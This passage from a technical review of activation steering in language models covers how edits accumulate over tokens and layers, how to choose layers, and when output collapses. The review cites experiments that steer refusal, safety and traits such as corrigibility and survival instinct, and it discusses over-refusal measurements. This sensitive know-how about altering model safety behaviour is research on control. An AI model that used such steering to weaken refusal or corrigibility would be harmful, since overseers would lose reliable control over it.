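The calculation above treats the risk at each token as constant, but steering can also make later tokens riskier than earlier ones. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how an edit spreads both up through all the later layers and forward to future tokens. It spreads forward through the *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for every earlier position that attention uses when the model computes a new token. Steering a position changes the entries that later layers store for it. If every position is steered, each new token is steered directly and also draws on entries already changed by earlier steering. The paper calls the result "oversteering". It offers this account as the intuition behind its method and doesn't measure the build-up.

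Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write down a simple equation for how steering carries over. Let s(t) be how closely the activation at token t matches the target behaviour, in standard deviations from its typical value. Then:

s(t + 1) = φ × s(t) + (1 − φ) × b + g × m(t) + noise

Here φ is the fraction of the match that persists from one token to the next, b is the level without steering, and m(t) is 1 if the operator steers token t and 0 otherwise. The symbol g is the effect of steering a single token, not a relative strength. Steering every token eventually shifts the match by g / (1 − φ). With invented values of φ = 0.8 and g = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 after one token, 0.34 after five and 0.5 in the long run, which is five times the effect of steering one token.

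Eshraghi and colleagues use the equation to analyse a controller that steers only some tokens, so applying the equation to steering on every token is an extrapolation. They do report, as earlier work had, that steering every token makes the text less fluent as the effect on behaviour grows.

The build-up in this equation levels off, so the equation can explain text that drifts but not text that locks into a loop. Research on repetition in unsteered models explains such loops. According to *LoopGuard* (2026), attention concentrates on a phrase as it recurs, which makes the same phrase more likely to come next. Many systems also save memory by discarding cache entries that receive little attention, so in a loop they keep the entries for the repeated text and discard those for the varied text that might have led the model elsewhere.

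A few tokens can decide whether a loop starts. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) generated 1,000 sequences and found the point where each degenerate one began to loop. It changed only the first two tokens there, choosing among the model's two most likely candidates, then let the model continue. The degeneration rate fell from 5.9% to 0.7% when sampling from the model's token probabilities, and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding.

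Steering could make a repetition loop more likely to start, because it raises the scores of a few tokens related to the concept, and harder to break, because it keeps raising them after the first repeat. Changing two tokens might therefore help less in a steered model, since the vector would still be applied at the third. This is an inference from separate findings, as no experiment described here followed a loop token by token under steering.

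Models sometimes return to the task while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders to pull models off topic. They found that replies recovered partway through in 3.8% of cases for Llama 3.3 70B and in under 1% for smaller models. Being off topic is a milder failure than being stuck in a loop, so recovery from full collapse is probably even rarer.

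### Steering fewer tokens

If the effects of steering build up over a reply, an operator can reduce the damage by stopping the steering early. Early steering can still work because the opening of a reply constrains the rest. After a model has written "I can't help with that", it is likely to keep refusing even without the steering vector. This is consistent with the workshop paper's finding that early steering kept its effect.

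Belitsky and colleagues go further and edit only once. After the model has processed the prompt, they add steering vectors to the cached entries for its final token, at every layer, and then let the model write normally. They used this method to make small models reason step by step. Under greedy decoding, the method scored higher than ordinary activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. These scores measure accuracy, so they support the claim of greater stability only indirectly.

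Restricting steering to early positions doesn't rule out collapse. In its main experiments, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* steers the prompt and only the first three tokens of the reply. If its strength test followed the same schedule, that was enough to make nearly every reply collapse at a strength of 5. The test also edited sixteen layers at once, which may have mattered more than the number of tokens.

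Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, tested steering at different token positions as part of a method for making reasoning models safer. These models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and either part can contain harmful material. For each of twenty safety principles, such as preventing physical harm, the researchers computed a direction from the average unsafe activation to the average safe one. On a new prompt, the method adds a principle's direction only if the current activation is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one. The standard version does this once, at the end of the prompt.

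The alternative was to add the same directions at each of the first 2, 4 or 8 generated tokens, making each addition 10% weaker than the last. Li and colleagues compared these versions on 20 prompts each, using two DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A judge model, Gemini Flash, rated the safety of every output.

In the smaller model, 12 of the 20 outputs were unsafe without steering and 3 with the single edit. Steering the first 2 tokens left 6 unsafe, steering 4 left 10, and steering 8 left 14, which is worse than no steering. The larger model seemed to show the reverse, with 16 unsafe outputs without steering, 8 with the single edit and 3 with 8 steered tokens. Its unsafe rate fell by 0.40 with the single edit and by 0.65 with 8 steered tokens.

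Li and colleagues read the larger model's eight-token outputs and found text that was degenerate, repetitive or off topic. They note that a judge may rate such text as safe because it contains no usable harmful content. They kept the single edit as their method despite its lower score. They don't report how many of the 20 outputs had collapsed, so the true reduction is unknown. It can't be worked out from their check of the judges against human raters either, because they drew the samples from categories of safe and unsafe answers, with none for broken text.

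The comparison has other limits. The single edit acts on the prompt and the others act on the reply, so the position of the edits changes along with their number. The total push also grows, reaching about 5.7 times the first push over eight tokens. The test also used only 20 prompts. In the smaller model, the single edit cut unsafe outputs by 75% on those prompts, but it cut unsafe final answers by only 17% on 2,000 held-out prompts with somewhat different scoring. In the larger model, the reductions were 50% and 44%, respectively.

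Li and colleagues also varied the strength and the layer of the single edit. A strength of 2 worked best in both models. Lower values gave little or no gain, and 2.5 gave a smaller gain than 2. They scale the strength to the length of the residual stream, so at a strength of 2 each direction they add is twice as long as the stream. This is more than the relative strength of roughly 1.4 to 1.8 at which most of the models in Liu's tests collapsed.

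Steering at the last layer gave the best or joint best results in both models, which may explain how such a large edit could leave the text readable. Nothing computed after the last layer enters the key-value cache, so a single edit there can directly change only the first token of the reply. The model then continues from that token without steering. Eight edits override the model's choice of eight tokens in a row, at a strength that leaves the prompt much less influence over each one.

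## Which layer to steer

Li and colleagues got their best results from a single large edit at the last layer, while many other researchers steer the middle layers. The same vector, at the same steering strength α, can have no effect at one layer and ruin the text at another. Operators can test every layer, but they can save compute by using one of several methods to predict which layers are worth trying.

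### Why depth changes the effect

The residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers measured this in GPT-2-XL. Between layers 5 and 41, the length rose by about 4.5% per layer, or nearly fivefold. They suspect this happens because normalization lets a layer outweigh what earlier layers wrote by writing something slightly larger, whereas erasing it is hard. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in all the models it tested, at rates that differ even within one model family. In a few models, according to the LessWrong post, the stream shrinks over the last two layers.

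A steering vector of fixed length is stronger relative to the residual stream in early layers than in later ones. The following example uses invented stream lengths and a steering vector of length one.

| Layer | Length of the residual stream | Relative strength at α = 12 | α needed for a relative strength of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 35 | 180 | 0.07 | 90 |

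Liu estimated that refusal changes at a relative strength of about 0.5. At α = 12, only the edit at layer 5 is that strong. If the operator raises α to 90 to suit layer 35 and then moves the edit to layer 5, the relative strength rises to 4.5, roughly three times the level at which most of Liu's models collapsed.

The added vector stays in the stream up to the output, as in the formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. In the example, the vector of length 12 is 7% as long as the stream at layer 35, whether the operator added it there or at layer 5. But if the operator added it at layer 5, thirty layers have processed a stream that contains it, starting when it was 60% as long as the stream. Those layers can turn the change into a different answer or amplify the damage, whereas few layers remain to do either after a late edit.

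The example assumes that the vector has the same length at every layer. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps the raw difference between the two averages, whose length depends on the data. If that length grows across layers as fast as the stream's, a fixed α gives the same relative strength at every layer. To make layers comparable, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports both α and the relative strength, calculated from the typical length of the stream at the steered layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales each edit to the length of the stream at the edited token.

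Early layers are still poor places to steer when the relative strength is matched, because the concept may not yet exist there in a usable form. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested five kinds of next-word task, including arithmetic, capitals and opposites, on the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. A simple trained classifier separated the groups of prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers did not change the probability of the target word. With 2,304 numbers in each vector, a classifier can separate almost any two groups, whether or not the model uses the difference between them.

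Billa also pushed the stream in random directions by 1% of its length and measured how far the final token scores moved per unit of push. In all five tasks, steering tended to work least well at the layers most sensitive to these pushes. An early edit can therefore disturb the output considerably without moving it towards the target. Sensitivity and steering success both change with depth, however, so the correlation doesn't establish that sensitivity makes steering fail.

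### Testing every layer

The most thorough way to choose a layer is a full sweep. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ran sweeps on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The steps were:

1. Compute a steering vector at each candidate layer, in this case layers 10 to 31.
2. Steer at each layer with several strengths. Five values between 1 and 10 gave 110 combinations for each behaviour.
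3. Score the replies to a set of validation prompts, and discard combinations that break the text.
4. Keep the combination with the highest score for the behaviour, and measure it again on fresh prompts.

The third step matters because a judge model can score nonsense as the target behaviour, especially when that behaviour is hallucination. For open-ended replies, Hundia and colleagues kept a combination only if more than 28 of its 32 replies passed a fluency check. Most combinations had either fewer than 4 broken replies or a large majority of them broken, so a slightly different cut-off would have removed mostly the same ones. This suggests the text usually goes from mostly readable to mostly broken within one step of their grid.

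A sweep takes a lot of compute, and the operator has to repeat it for each model and behaviour. With 32 validation prompts, a difference of one or two replies can also determine which layer scores best.

### Scoring the next token

Arditi and colleagues used a cheaper procedure in 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, describe how it works. The operator computes a candidate vector for each combination of layer and prompt position, applies each one in turn, and looks only at the model's probabilities for the next token. The first measure is a refusal score:

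refusal score = log P(refusal tokens) − log P(all other tokens)

The refusal tokens are a short list of common openings for a refusal. The score is positive when the steered model is more likely to begin with one of them than with anything else. The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how much steering has changed the probabilities as a whole:

KL = Σ q(z) × log(q(z) / q′(z))

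Here q(z) is the probability of token z without steering and q′(z) its probability with steering. Suppose the unsteered model gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%. The divergence is 0.02 if steering changes these to 60% and 40%, and 2.4 if it leaves 5% on each and moves the other 90% to a hyphen. The procedure looks for a candidate with a strong effect on refusal and a low divergence, so it rejects layers where the edit disrupts the model's predictions in general.

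Neither measure can detect a reply that starts well but begins repeating itself fifty tokens later. The divergence also rises when steering succeeds, because changing a reply's opening from "Sure" to "Sorry" requires very different probabilities. The filter is therefore most informative on prompts where the behaviour should not change.

Marbut and colleagues added a second stage for some of their vectors. They kept the best 2.5% of candidates on the two scores, generated 25 tokens for each of 25 prompts, and used a judge model to choose the winner. This catches early collapse, but 25 tokens are too few to reveal late collapse. They used the original procedure without comparing it with a full sweep, so their results don't show how much of the best layer's effect the procedure recovers.

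A layer chosen for one vector may not suit another. The models in one study contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Vectors computed from a single expert recovered on average 78% of the ordinary vector's effect when the search could choose their layer and position freely, but only 54% when they had to use the layer and position chosen for the ordinary vector.

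### Measuring separation with d′

Hundia and colleagues select layers without any steered runs. They use the *discriminability index*, d′, which measures how cleanly the two sets of example texts separate along the steering vector. At each layer, the operator projects every example's activation onto the line between the two averages and rescales the line so that the averages sit at −1 and +1. The distance between them is then always 2, and d′ depends only on how widely the examples scatter:

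d′ = 2 / √(½ × (variance of one set + variance of the other))

If both sets have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the sets barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. The calculation reuses the activations the operator used to build the vector, so it needs almost no extra compute. The operator then tests strengths only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes 5 runs instead of 110, or at the top three layers, which takes 15.

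The tests covered five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows how much of the best layer's improvement over the unsteered model each shortcut recovered. The figures are medians across combinations of model and behaviour.

| Task, and tokens used to build the vector | Layer with highest d′ | Best of the top three |
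|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended: average over the whole reply | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended: last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended: last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

Some results were far below the medians. With vectors from the last token of the reply, even the top three layers recovered only 33% of the best layer's gain for corrigibility in Qwen, 29% for sycophancy and 17% for hallucination. The method did better on Qwen with averaged vectors, except on survival instinct, where no layer raised the score by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vector from the last token of the prompt raised the same score from 0.41 to 0.99 at its best layer. The problem was therefore the averaged vector, and no method of choosing layers could have produced a large gain with it.

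Llama also had failures. With vectors from the last prompt token, its hallucination score reached 0.60 at the top three layers, compared with 0.97 at the best layer. In the multiple-choice tests, the hallucination score fell further below its best-layer value than any other score did, in all three models.

The success of d′ is compatible with Billa's finding that groups can separate at layers where steering does nothing, because d′ measures separation only along the vector that the operator will add, while a trained classifier can use any direction. Hundia and colleagues also left out the first ten layers, where good separation may be most misleading.

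Refusal wasn't among the five behaviours, so the evidence for using d′ in safety steering is indirect. A high d′ also doesn't indicate how strongly an operator can steer before the text breaks down. These experiments used the fluency check to find that limit during the search for a strength.

### Reading the answer from a layer

Billa's own predictor uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to find the token the model would choose if it stopped there. The predictor is the share of prompts for which that token is the right answer, and the operator steers at the layer where this share is highest.

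In Gemma 2 2B, the share was zero through layer 15 for all five tasks and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The table shows how much steering at the layers picked by different methods raised the probability of the target word. The final layer was excluded from the logit lens.

| Task | Best layer | Logit lens | Always layer 24 | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
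| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The logit lens identified the best layer or one within 1% of its effect every time. When Billa included the final layer as an option, the logit lens selected it for geography, where it produced only 0.1% of the best layer's effect. Always steering at layer 24 worked almost as well on four of the five tasks, so for this model most of the benefit came from knowing to steer late. The vectors for word changes and analogies came from only four and three examples of the target word, respectively, fewer than the ten Billa recommends.

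The predictor requires a single correct next token, so it doesn't apply to sycophancy or corrigibility. It is more useful for ruling out concepts that a difference-of-means vector can't steer at any layer. Across two dozen controlled pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or heavy and light, the rank correlation between the highest share at any layer and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of that correlation comes from concepts that scored close to zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in the two weakest models, Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

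### Middle layers or late layers

Researchers commonly steer at the middle of the model or a little above it. *Steering Awareness*, for example, adds its vectors at about two-thirds of the model's depth because earlier work found the greatest influence on meaning there.

For refusal, the most direct comparison comes from Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025), who divided a model into three blocks of layers and steered each block in turn. Their method, *SCANS*, is designed to reduce needless refusals. It adds a refusal vector when a request looks harmful and subtracts it when the request looks harmless. The harmless requests in the table come from XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill the lights in a room. The table also gives the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text.

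| Model and steered layers | Perplexity | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, none | 7.76 | 58.0% | 100% |
| Early | 2,946 | – | – |
| Middle | 9.32 | 9.2% | 99.3% |
| Late | 8.15 | 12.0% | 98.9% |
| Vicuna 7B, none | 7.34 | 20.8% | 97.4% |
| Early | 15,433 | – | – |
| Middle | 11.53 | 5.6% | 99.0% |
| Late | 7.85 | 7.6% | 93.4% |

Steering the early layers destroyed the text, and Cao and colleagues didn't score refusals for those layers. Steering the middle layers controlled refusal slightly better than steering the late ones, but it damaged the text more. In Vicuna, it raised perplexity by 57%, compared with 7% for the late layers. They identified refusals by searching for set phrases, so a garbled reply to a harmless request could count as a helpful one. They also had people check replies, but the higher perplexity is still a reason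 to doubt that the middle layers are clearly better.

Cao and colleagues also projected the vectors from each block onto the vocabulary. In Llama 2, the ten words most associated with the middle block included "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot", while the lists for the other two blocks contained no refusal words. They take this as evidence that the middle layers are critical for safety. Yet steering the late layers worked almost as well, so the word lists are a poor predictor of where steering will succeed. Steering a block also edits ten or eleven layers at once, a much larger change than steering a single layer, which may exaggerate how fragile the early layers are.

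In Billa's results, late layers worked better for steering facts. A vector meant to push the model from London towards Paris had no effect at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or OLMo 2 1B. At layer 22 of 26 in Gemma and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo, it made the models continue prompts about Big Ben with Paris. In Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal direction already separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at the middle layer, and steering refusal worked from that layer onwards. At strengths of 2 and above, steering at the chosen layer made the text repetitive.

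The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. A test that measures the probability of one next word favors edits close to the output, which can raise that word's score directly. Refusing a request involves a decision about the whole reply, so the edit must come early enough for later layers to carry that decision out. *Angular Steering* likewise found that the refusal signal peaks at an intermediate depth and then weakens slightly, though it still distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in the deeper layers.

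Steering at a very late layer can also require more strength. *Look Before You Steer*, whose 2-billion-parameter model collapsed at layer 24, tested a 9-billion-parameter model as well, at 86% of its depth. Most features there needed more strength than the highest value tested to have the intended effect.

For refusal, the middle layers are a reasonable place to start, provided the operator also tries a few later layers and compares text quality. The evidence against steering at the earliest layers is much stronger than the evidence for any particular layer above them.

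### Collapse at the last layer

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, explain how an edit at the last layer can cause collapse. They study *directional ablation*, which removes part of the stream instead of adding a fixed vector:

h ← h − s(h·u)u

Here u is a direction of length one, and h·u is how far the stream extends along it. At s = 1 the edit removes that component completely, while a negative s amplifies it. After the last layer, only the final normalization and the output matrix remain, so Dang and Ngo could work out the effect exactly. Apart from an overall scaling that doesn't alter the ranking of tokens, the edit changes the token scores by:

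−s × √d × κ × f

In this formula, d is the number of entries in the stream, κ is the cosine of the angle between the stream and u, and f is a fixed list with one number per token. The list determines which tokens rise or fall, and κ determines by how much. Across eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the formula predicted the first steered token correctly on 96.1% of prompts.

The trouble is that last-layer activations all point in roughly the same direction, whatever the text is about. If the refusal direction overlaps with this shared direction, κ is large on every prompt, including harmless ones. The edit then pushes the same tokens at every step. To predict when this takes over, Dang and Ngo define a collapse index:

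β = s × √d × |κ| × (spread of f) / (spread of the model's own token scores)

When β exceeds 1, the edit outweighs the model's own token predictions, and the model keeps producing the same few tokens. β was above 1 in only 6 of 144 test configurations. All six used standard ablation on Gemma 2 9B, and half of their replies collapsed into repetition. In the other 138, β was at most 0.90 and the average collapse rate was 0.6%. Because β exceeded 1 in only one model, the threshold needs testing on others.

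To reduce collapse, Dang and Ngo remove the shared direction from u before using it. This cut the collapse rate in Gemma 2 9B from 50% to 1%. It also helped when they used a negative s to strengthen refusal. The standard direction made 31% of replies collapse at s = −1 and at least 95% at s = −1.5, while the text stayed fluent down to s = −2 with the corrected direction.

They don't cover adding vectors or steering at earlier layers, but part of the algebra also applies to adding a vector at the last layer. For ablation, the length removed divided by the length of the stream is s|κ|, so β is this relative strength multiplied by a factor for how strongly the direction moves the token scores. For an added vector, the expression is the same, with its relative strength g in place of s|κ|. Whether additive steering also collapses near β = 1 is an open question.

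Even with the corrected direction, an edit at the last layer mostly changes word choice. Dang and Ngo tried to remove emotions such as sadness and anger from generated text. At s = 3, the edit removed 60% of the emotional vocabulary, but a judge's rating of the emotion fell by only 19 points out of 100. The same edit substantially changed more than half of the answers to unrelated, harmless prompts.

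## What changes when many layers are steered

An operator can steer one layer, several, or all of them, and the steered layers are called the *layer window*. The change made at each layer stays in the residual stream and adds to the others, so a strength that is harmless at one layer can cause output collapse when applied at thirty layers.

### How the pushes add up

Suppose the operator adds a vector of relative strength g at each of K layers. If the layers did nothing in between, the stream would end up containing the sum of the K vectors. Let ρ be the average cosine between pairs of vectors, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum then has a relative strength of:

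g × √(K + K(K − 1)ρ)

Steering K layers, each with relative strength g, gives a total of gK if the vectors are parallel but only g√K if they are at right angles to each other. Some operators therefore divide the strength at each layer by √K. The table shows the totals for 32 layers, first with a relative strength of 0.1 at each layer and then with 0.1/√32, or about 0.018.

| Average cosine between vectors | Total at 0.1 per layer | Total at 0.1/√32 per layer |
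|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.65 | 2.60 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.57 |

In Liu's single-neuron tests, refusal changed at a relative strength of about 0.5, and most models collapsed between roughly 1.4 and 1.8. Thirty-two pushes of 0.1 could total about 0.57 if the vectors are at right angles, which is just enough to change refusal. If the vectors all point the same way, the total is 3.2, about twice the strength at which most models collapsed. Dividing by √K keeps the total at the level of a single push only if the vectors are at right angles.

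Real steering vectors fall between these extremes. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, compared the vectors from different layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. For layers 13 to 19, the average cosine similarity between vectors was 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, while vectors from early layers were nearly at right angles. Some similarity is expected, because most of the difference between two sets of texts at layer 15 is still in the residual stream at layer 16, so adding both layers' vectors partly adds the same difference twice.

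The formula assumes that the residual stream keeps the same length throughout. If its length grows by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2-XL, the total for 32 parallel pushes of 0.1 falls from 3.2 to about 1.75. If the pushes are at right angles to each other, the total falls from 0.57 to about 0.33.

More seriously, the formula ignores how later layers react to earlier edits. They may strengthen the change, cancel part of it or disturb something unrelated. Operators also usually compute the vectors from unsteered runs, so by the third or fourth edit they are adding a vector to activations that may be quite unlike those it was computed from. The formula can therefore help identify risky settings, but it can't predict the exact point of collapse.

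### All 32 layers at once

Nelwan and Wicaksono steered every layer of both models towards six traits, using yes/no questions such as whether the model has conscious experiences or wants to create allies. They added a contrastive vector at each layer for every new token. In one version α was 1 at every layer, and in the other it was 1/√K, or about 0.18 for K = 32 layers.

They measured the probability of the answer that matches the trait, which is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. They also had the model explain its answer in 200 tokens and measured the explanation's perplexity with GPT-2 Medium, a small language model. The table shows the results for Llama, with changes in probability given in percentage points. "Collapse" is the paper's label.

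| Trait | Matching answer, unsteered | Change at α = 1 | Perplexity change | Change at α = 1/√32 | Perplexity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 81.7% | −31.2 | collapse | +8.3 | +2.6 |
| Christianity | 68.9% | −11.9 | −9.4 | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| Creating allies | 81.2% | −31.2 | collapse | +11.7 | +14.4 |
| Maximizing impact | 77.3% | −27.3 | +4,607 | +7.9 | +2.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.1% | −31.6 | −17.0 | +7.9 | +6.8 |
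| Cognitive enhancement | 74.2% | −24.2 | collapse | +11.4 | +4.8 |

At α = 1, the probability of the matching answer was 50% or 50.5% for five of the six traits. A model that answered "Yes" to everything would get about that score if "No" were the matching answer to half the questions. The printed examples fit this explanation. On questions about consciousness, allies and impact where the unsteered model gave "Yes" a probability of 1% or less, steering all the layers raised it to 99% or 100%. The model's answer no longer depended on the question, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict for very strong steering.

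Perplexity fell for two of the traits, but since repetitive text also has a low perplexity, this doesn't show that the explanations were readable.

With the smaller α, steering all the layers helped on every trait and raised perplexity only modestly. Dividing by √K cut the strength by a factor of 5.7, and a similar cut chosen by another rule might have worked as well. Steering three layers chosen separately for each question, at α = 1, was more effective and raised the matching answer by 14 to 20 points.

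Steering had little effect on Aya, moving its probabilities by at most 1.2 points under either version and its perplexity by less than 1. Most of Aya's answers already matched the traits, so its probabilities had little room to rise, but they had as much room to fall as Llama's.

### Same number of layers, different results

Perplexity can rise sharply even when only three to five layers are steered. In the same study, Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 942 cases at these window sizes in which it rose by more than 100. All of them occurred at α = 1, and 915 came from a single combination of trait and model, "creating allies" in Llama. That combination had 30 such cases with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five.

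The next table shows the average change in perplexity for this combination with two sets of layers. The first set contains the layers with the largest measured effect on the test questions. The second was chosen by LayerNavigator, a method that scores layers without using the correct answers.

| Choice of layers | α | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
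| Largest measured effect | 1 | +2 | +5 | +160 | +810 | +810 |
| Largest measured effect | 1/√K | +2 | +3 | +7 | +7 | +9 |
| LayerNavigator | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 | +6 |
| LayerNavigator | 1/√K | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

The paper explains the collapse in two ways. An appendix attributes it to accumulated magnitude, because perplexity stayed nearly flat when α shrank as K grew. The main text attributes it to direction, because the stream's length at the final layer didn't change during collapse, while the steering direction displaced everything else in it. These explanations are compatible, since a larger total push can turn the stream further towards the steering direction. But the evidence for this displacement is limited to one traced reply and a plot of 11 prompts, all from the same combination.

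With an average cosine of 0.65, the total push in the scaled version would be 1.5 times a single push at three layers and 1.9 times at five, although the appendix also describes it as roughly fixed. Without scaling, the total would be 2.6 and 4.2 times a single push.

Nelwan and Wicaksono hypothesize that collapse depends more on the model and the task than on which layers are steered. Steering the same sets of layers broke Llama's text but left Aya's almost unchanged. However, Aya's vectors also moved the token scores about a tenth as much per layer, a figure they call provisional, so a simpler explanation is that Aya was steered much more weakly at the same α.

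The LayerNavigator results also count against a strong version of the hypothesis. With the same model, trait, α and number of layers, steering layers 15, 16 and 31 (counting from 0) raised perplexity by 160, while steering layers 12 to 14 raised it by 2. Layer 31 is the last layer and may be responsible, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The model and task may determine whether collapse is possible, with the choice of layers determining whether a given edit causes it.

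Answers can also go wrong while the text remains fluent, and a check for readable text would miss most of this damage. Across all test questions, steering the five layers with the largest average effect corrected 228 wrong answers but made 249 correct ones wrong. On consciousness, it lowered the matching answer by 24.5 points while raising perplexity by only 11.

The number of steered layers can be misleading. Nelwan and Wicaksono searched all 4,960 possible sets of three layers for the best one for each question. Where steering had room to help, the best set included one of the three lowest layers in 33% of cases for Llama and 61% for Aya. The low layer contributed almost nothing, so many of the best three-layer edits were effectively two-layer edits. It added 0.02 points for Llama and 0.15 for Aya, compared with 8.0 and 7.3 when the third layer was a useful middle layer.

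The best set also varied from one question to the next, so the researchers trained a small network to rank the layers from the text of the prompt. Their system adds layers in that order and stops when another layer no longer improves the answer. It used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. For the "creating allies" trait in Llama, perplexity rose by 20, compared with 45 when always steering three layers, but the gain fell from 15.9 points to 10.6. On the other traits, the system lost little or none of the gain. All the questions were about personality and belief, and the researchers didn't test refusals of harmful requests.

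### One strong edit or many weak ones

Steering every layer can give much the same result as steering one layer if the operator lowers the strength enough. Deshpande and colleagues compared the two in their study of synthetic training data. They steered OLMo 2 7B to write answers that the source document it was given didn't support, then trained a detector on those answers. The steering vectors all had length one, so the strengths are comparable within the study.

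The best single-layer setting, a strength of 9.0 at layer 6, produced a detector with an AUROC of 0.692. The best all-layer setting, a strength of 0.7, produced one with an AUROC of 0.697. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unsupported answer above a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The difference of 0.005 between the best of 24 single-layer settings and the best of 7 all-layer settings is too small to matter.

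OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers, so pushes of 0.7 at every layer add up to 4.0 if the vectors are at right angles and 22.4 if they are parallel. An average cosine of 0.13 between the vectors would make the total 9.0, the same as the single edit. The two settings may therefore have been similar in overall size, although a push of 9.0 at layer 6 is larger relative to the residual stream than the same push near the last layer. Steering all 32 layers at strength 9.0 would add a total of between 51 and 288.

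This comparison covers one concept and one way of computing the vector. It also measures whether the text was useful for training a detector, not whether it was coherent. It supports steering every layer to avoid searching for the best layer, but it provides no evidence that doing so improves the text.

### Rotating the stream at many layers

Steering a wide window of layers looks much safer in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues, 2026). Their method rotates the residual stream instead of adding a vector to it, which changes the stream's direction but not its length. At each chosen layer, the rotation acts only on the part of the stream that lies in a learned subspace. In their main tests, this subspace had 35 dimensions, while the largest model's stream had 3,584. Training rewards the desired replies and penalizes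 changes to the model's output on unrelated instructions.

One experiment varied the number of steered layers in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with 28 layers. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe text, rated replies to 200 harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 4. The average rating was 2.62 without steering. Rotating the activations in one layer lowered it to 1.89 or 2.15, depending on the variant of the method, and rotating them in two layers lowered it to 1.01 or 1.06. The average stayed close to 1 when more layers were rotated, up to all 28.

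The effect of steering 28 layers on text quality is less clear. Bunin and colleagues state that they measured accuracy and perplexity after every intervention, but they report only the safety score for the layer sweep. They give the quality measures for the settings they selected. With two rotated layers, perplexity on ordinary text went from 26.4 to 24.5 or 26.1, and accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 60% to 58% or 65%.

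Another method in the same tests adds a single learned direction. With two steered layers, it reduced the share of replies judged unsafe from 52% to 2%, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 60% to 4%. Its safety score was nearly flat between 1 and 28 layers, so a flat safety curve doesn't rule out collapse, which is why the missing figures matter.

Results on Falcon 3 7B, a base model with no safety training, provide some evidence that steering a wide window of layers can preserve quality. Rotating 20 of its 28 layers reduced the share of replies judged unsafe from 73% to 20% or 29%. Perplexity rose from 6.1 to at most 6.4, and mathematics accuracy fell from 60% to 56% or 55%. But the perplexity test uses existing text, so it can't detect looping replies. The researchers also didn't measure over-refusal after steering, and they note that a model that refuses every request would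 pass their check on harmless prompts.

A large enough rotation can make text unreadable even though it preserves the stream's length, because it can turn the stream towards something later layers can't use. The results more likely stayed stable because Bunin and colleagues trained the rotations at all the chosen layers together, against the model's final output. Training can then shrink each rotation as the window grows and adjust it to how later layers respond. An operator who computes a separate vector for each layer and adds them all doesn't get this correction.

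### Making the vectors point the same way

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, focus on the angles between vectors. They argue that vectors computed separately at each layer can work against one another, which weakens the intended effect and damages the text. Their method uses features from sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma 2 2B and five layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It builds the vectors in four steps:

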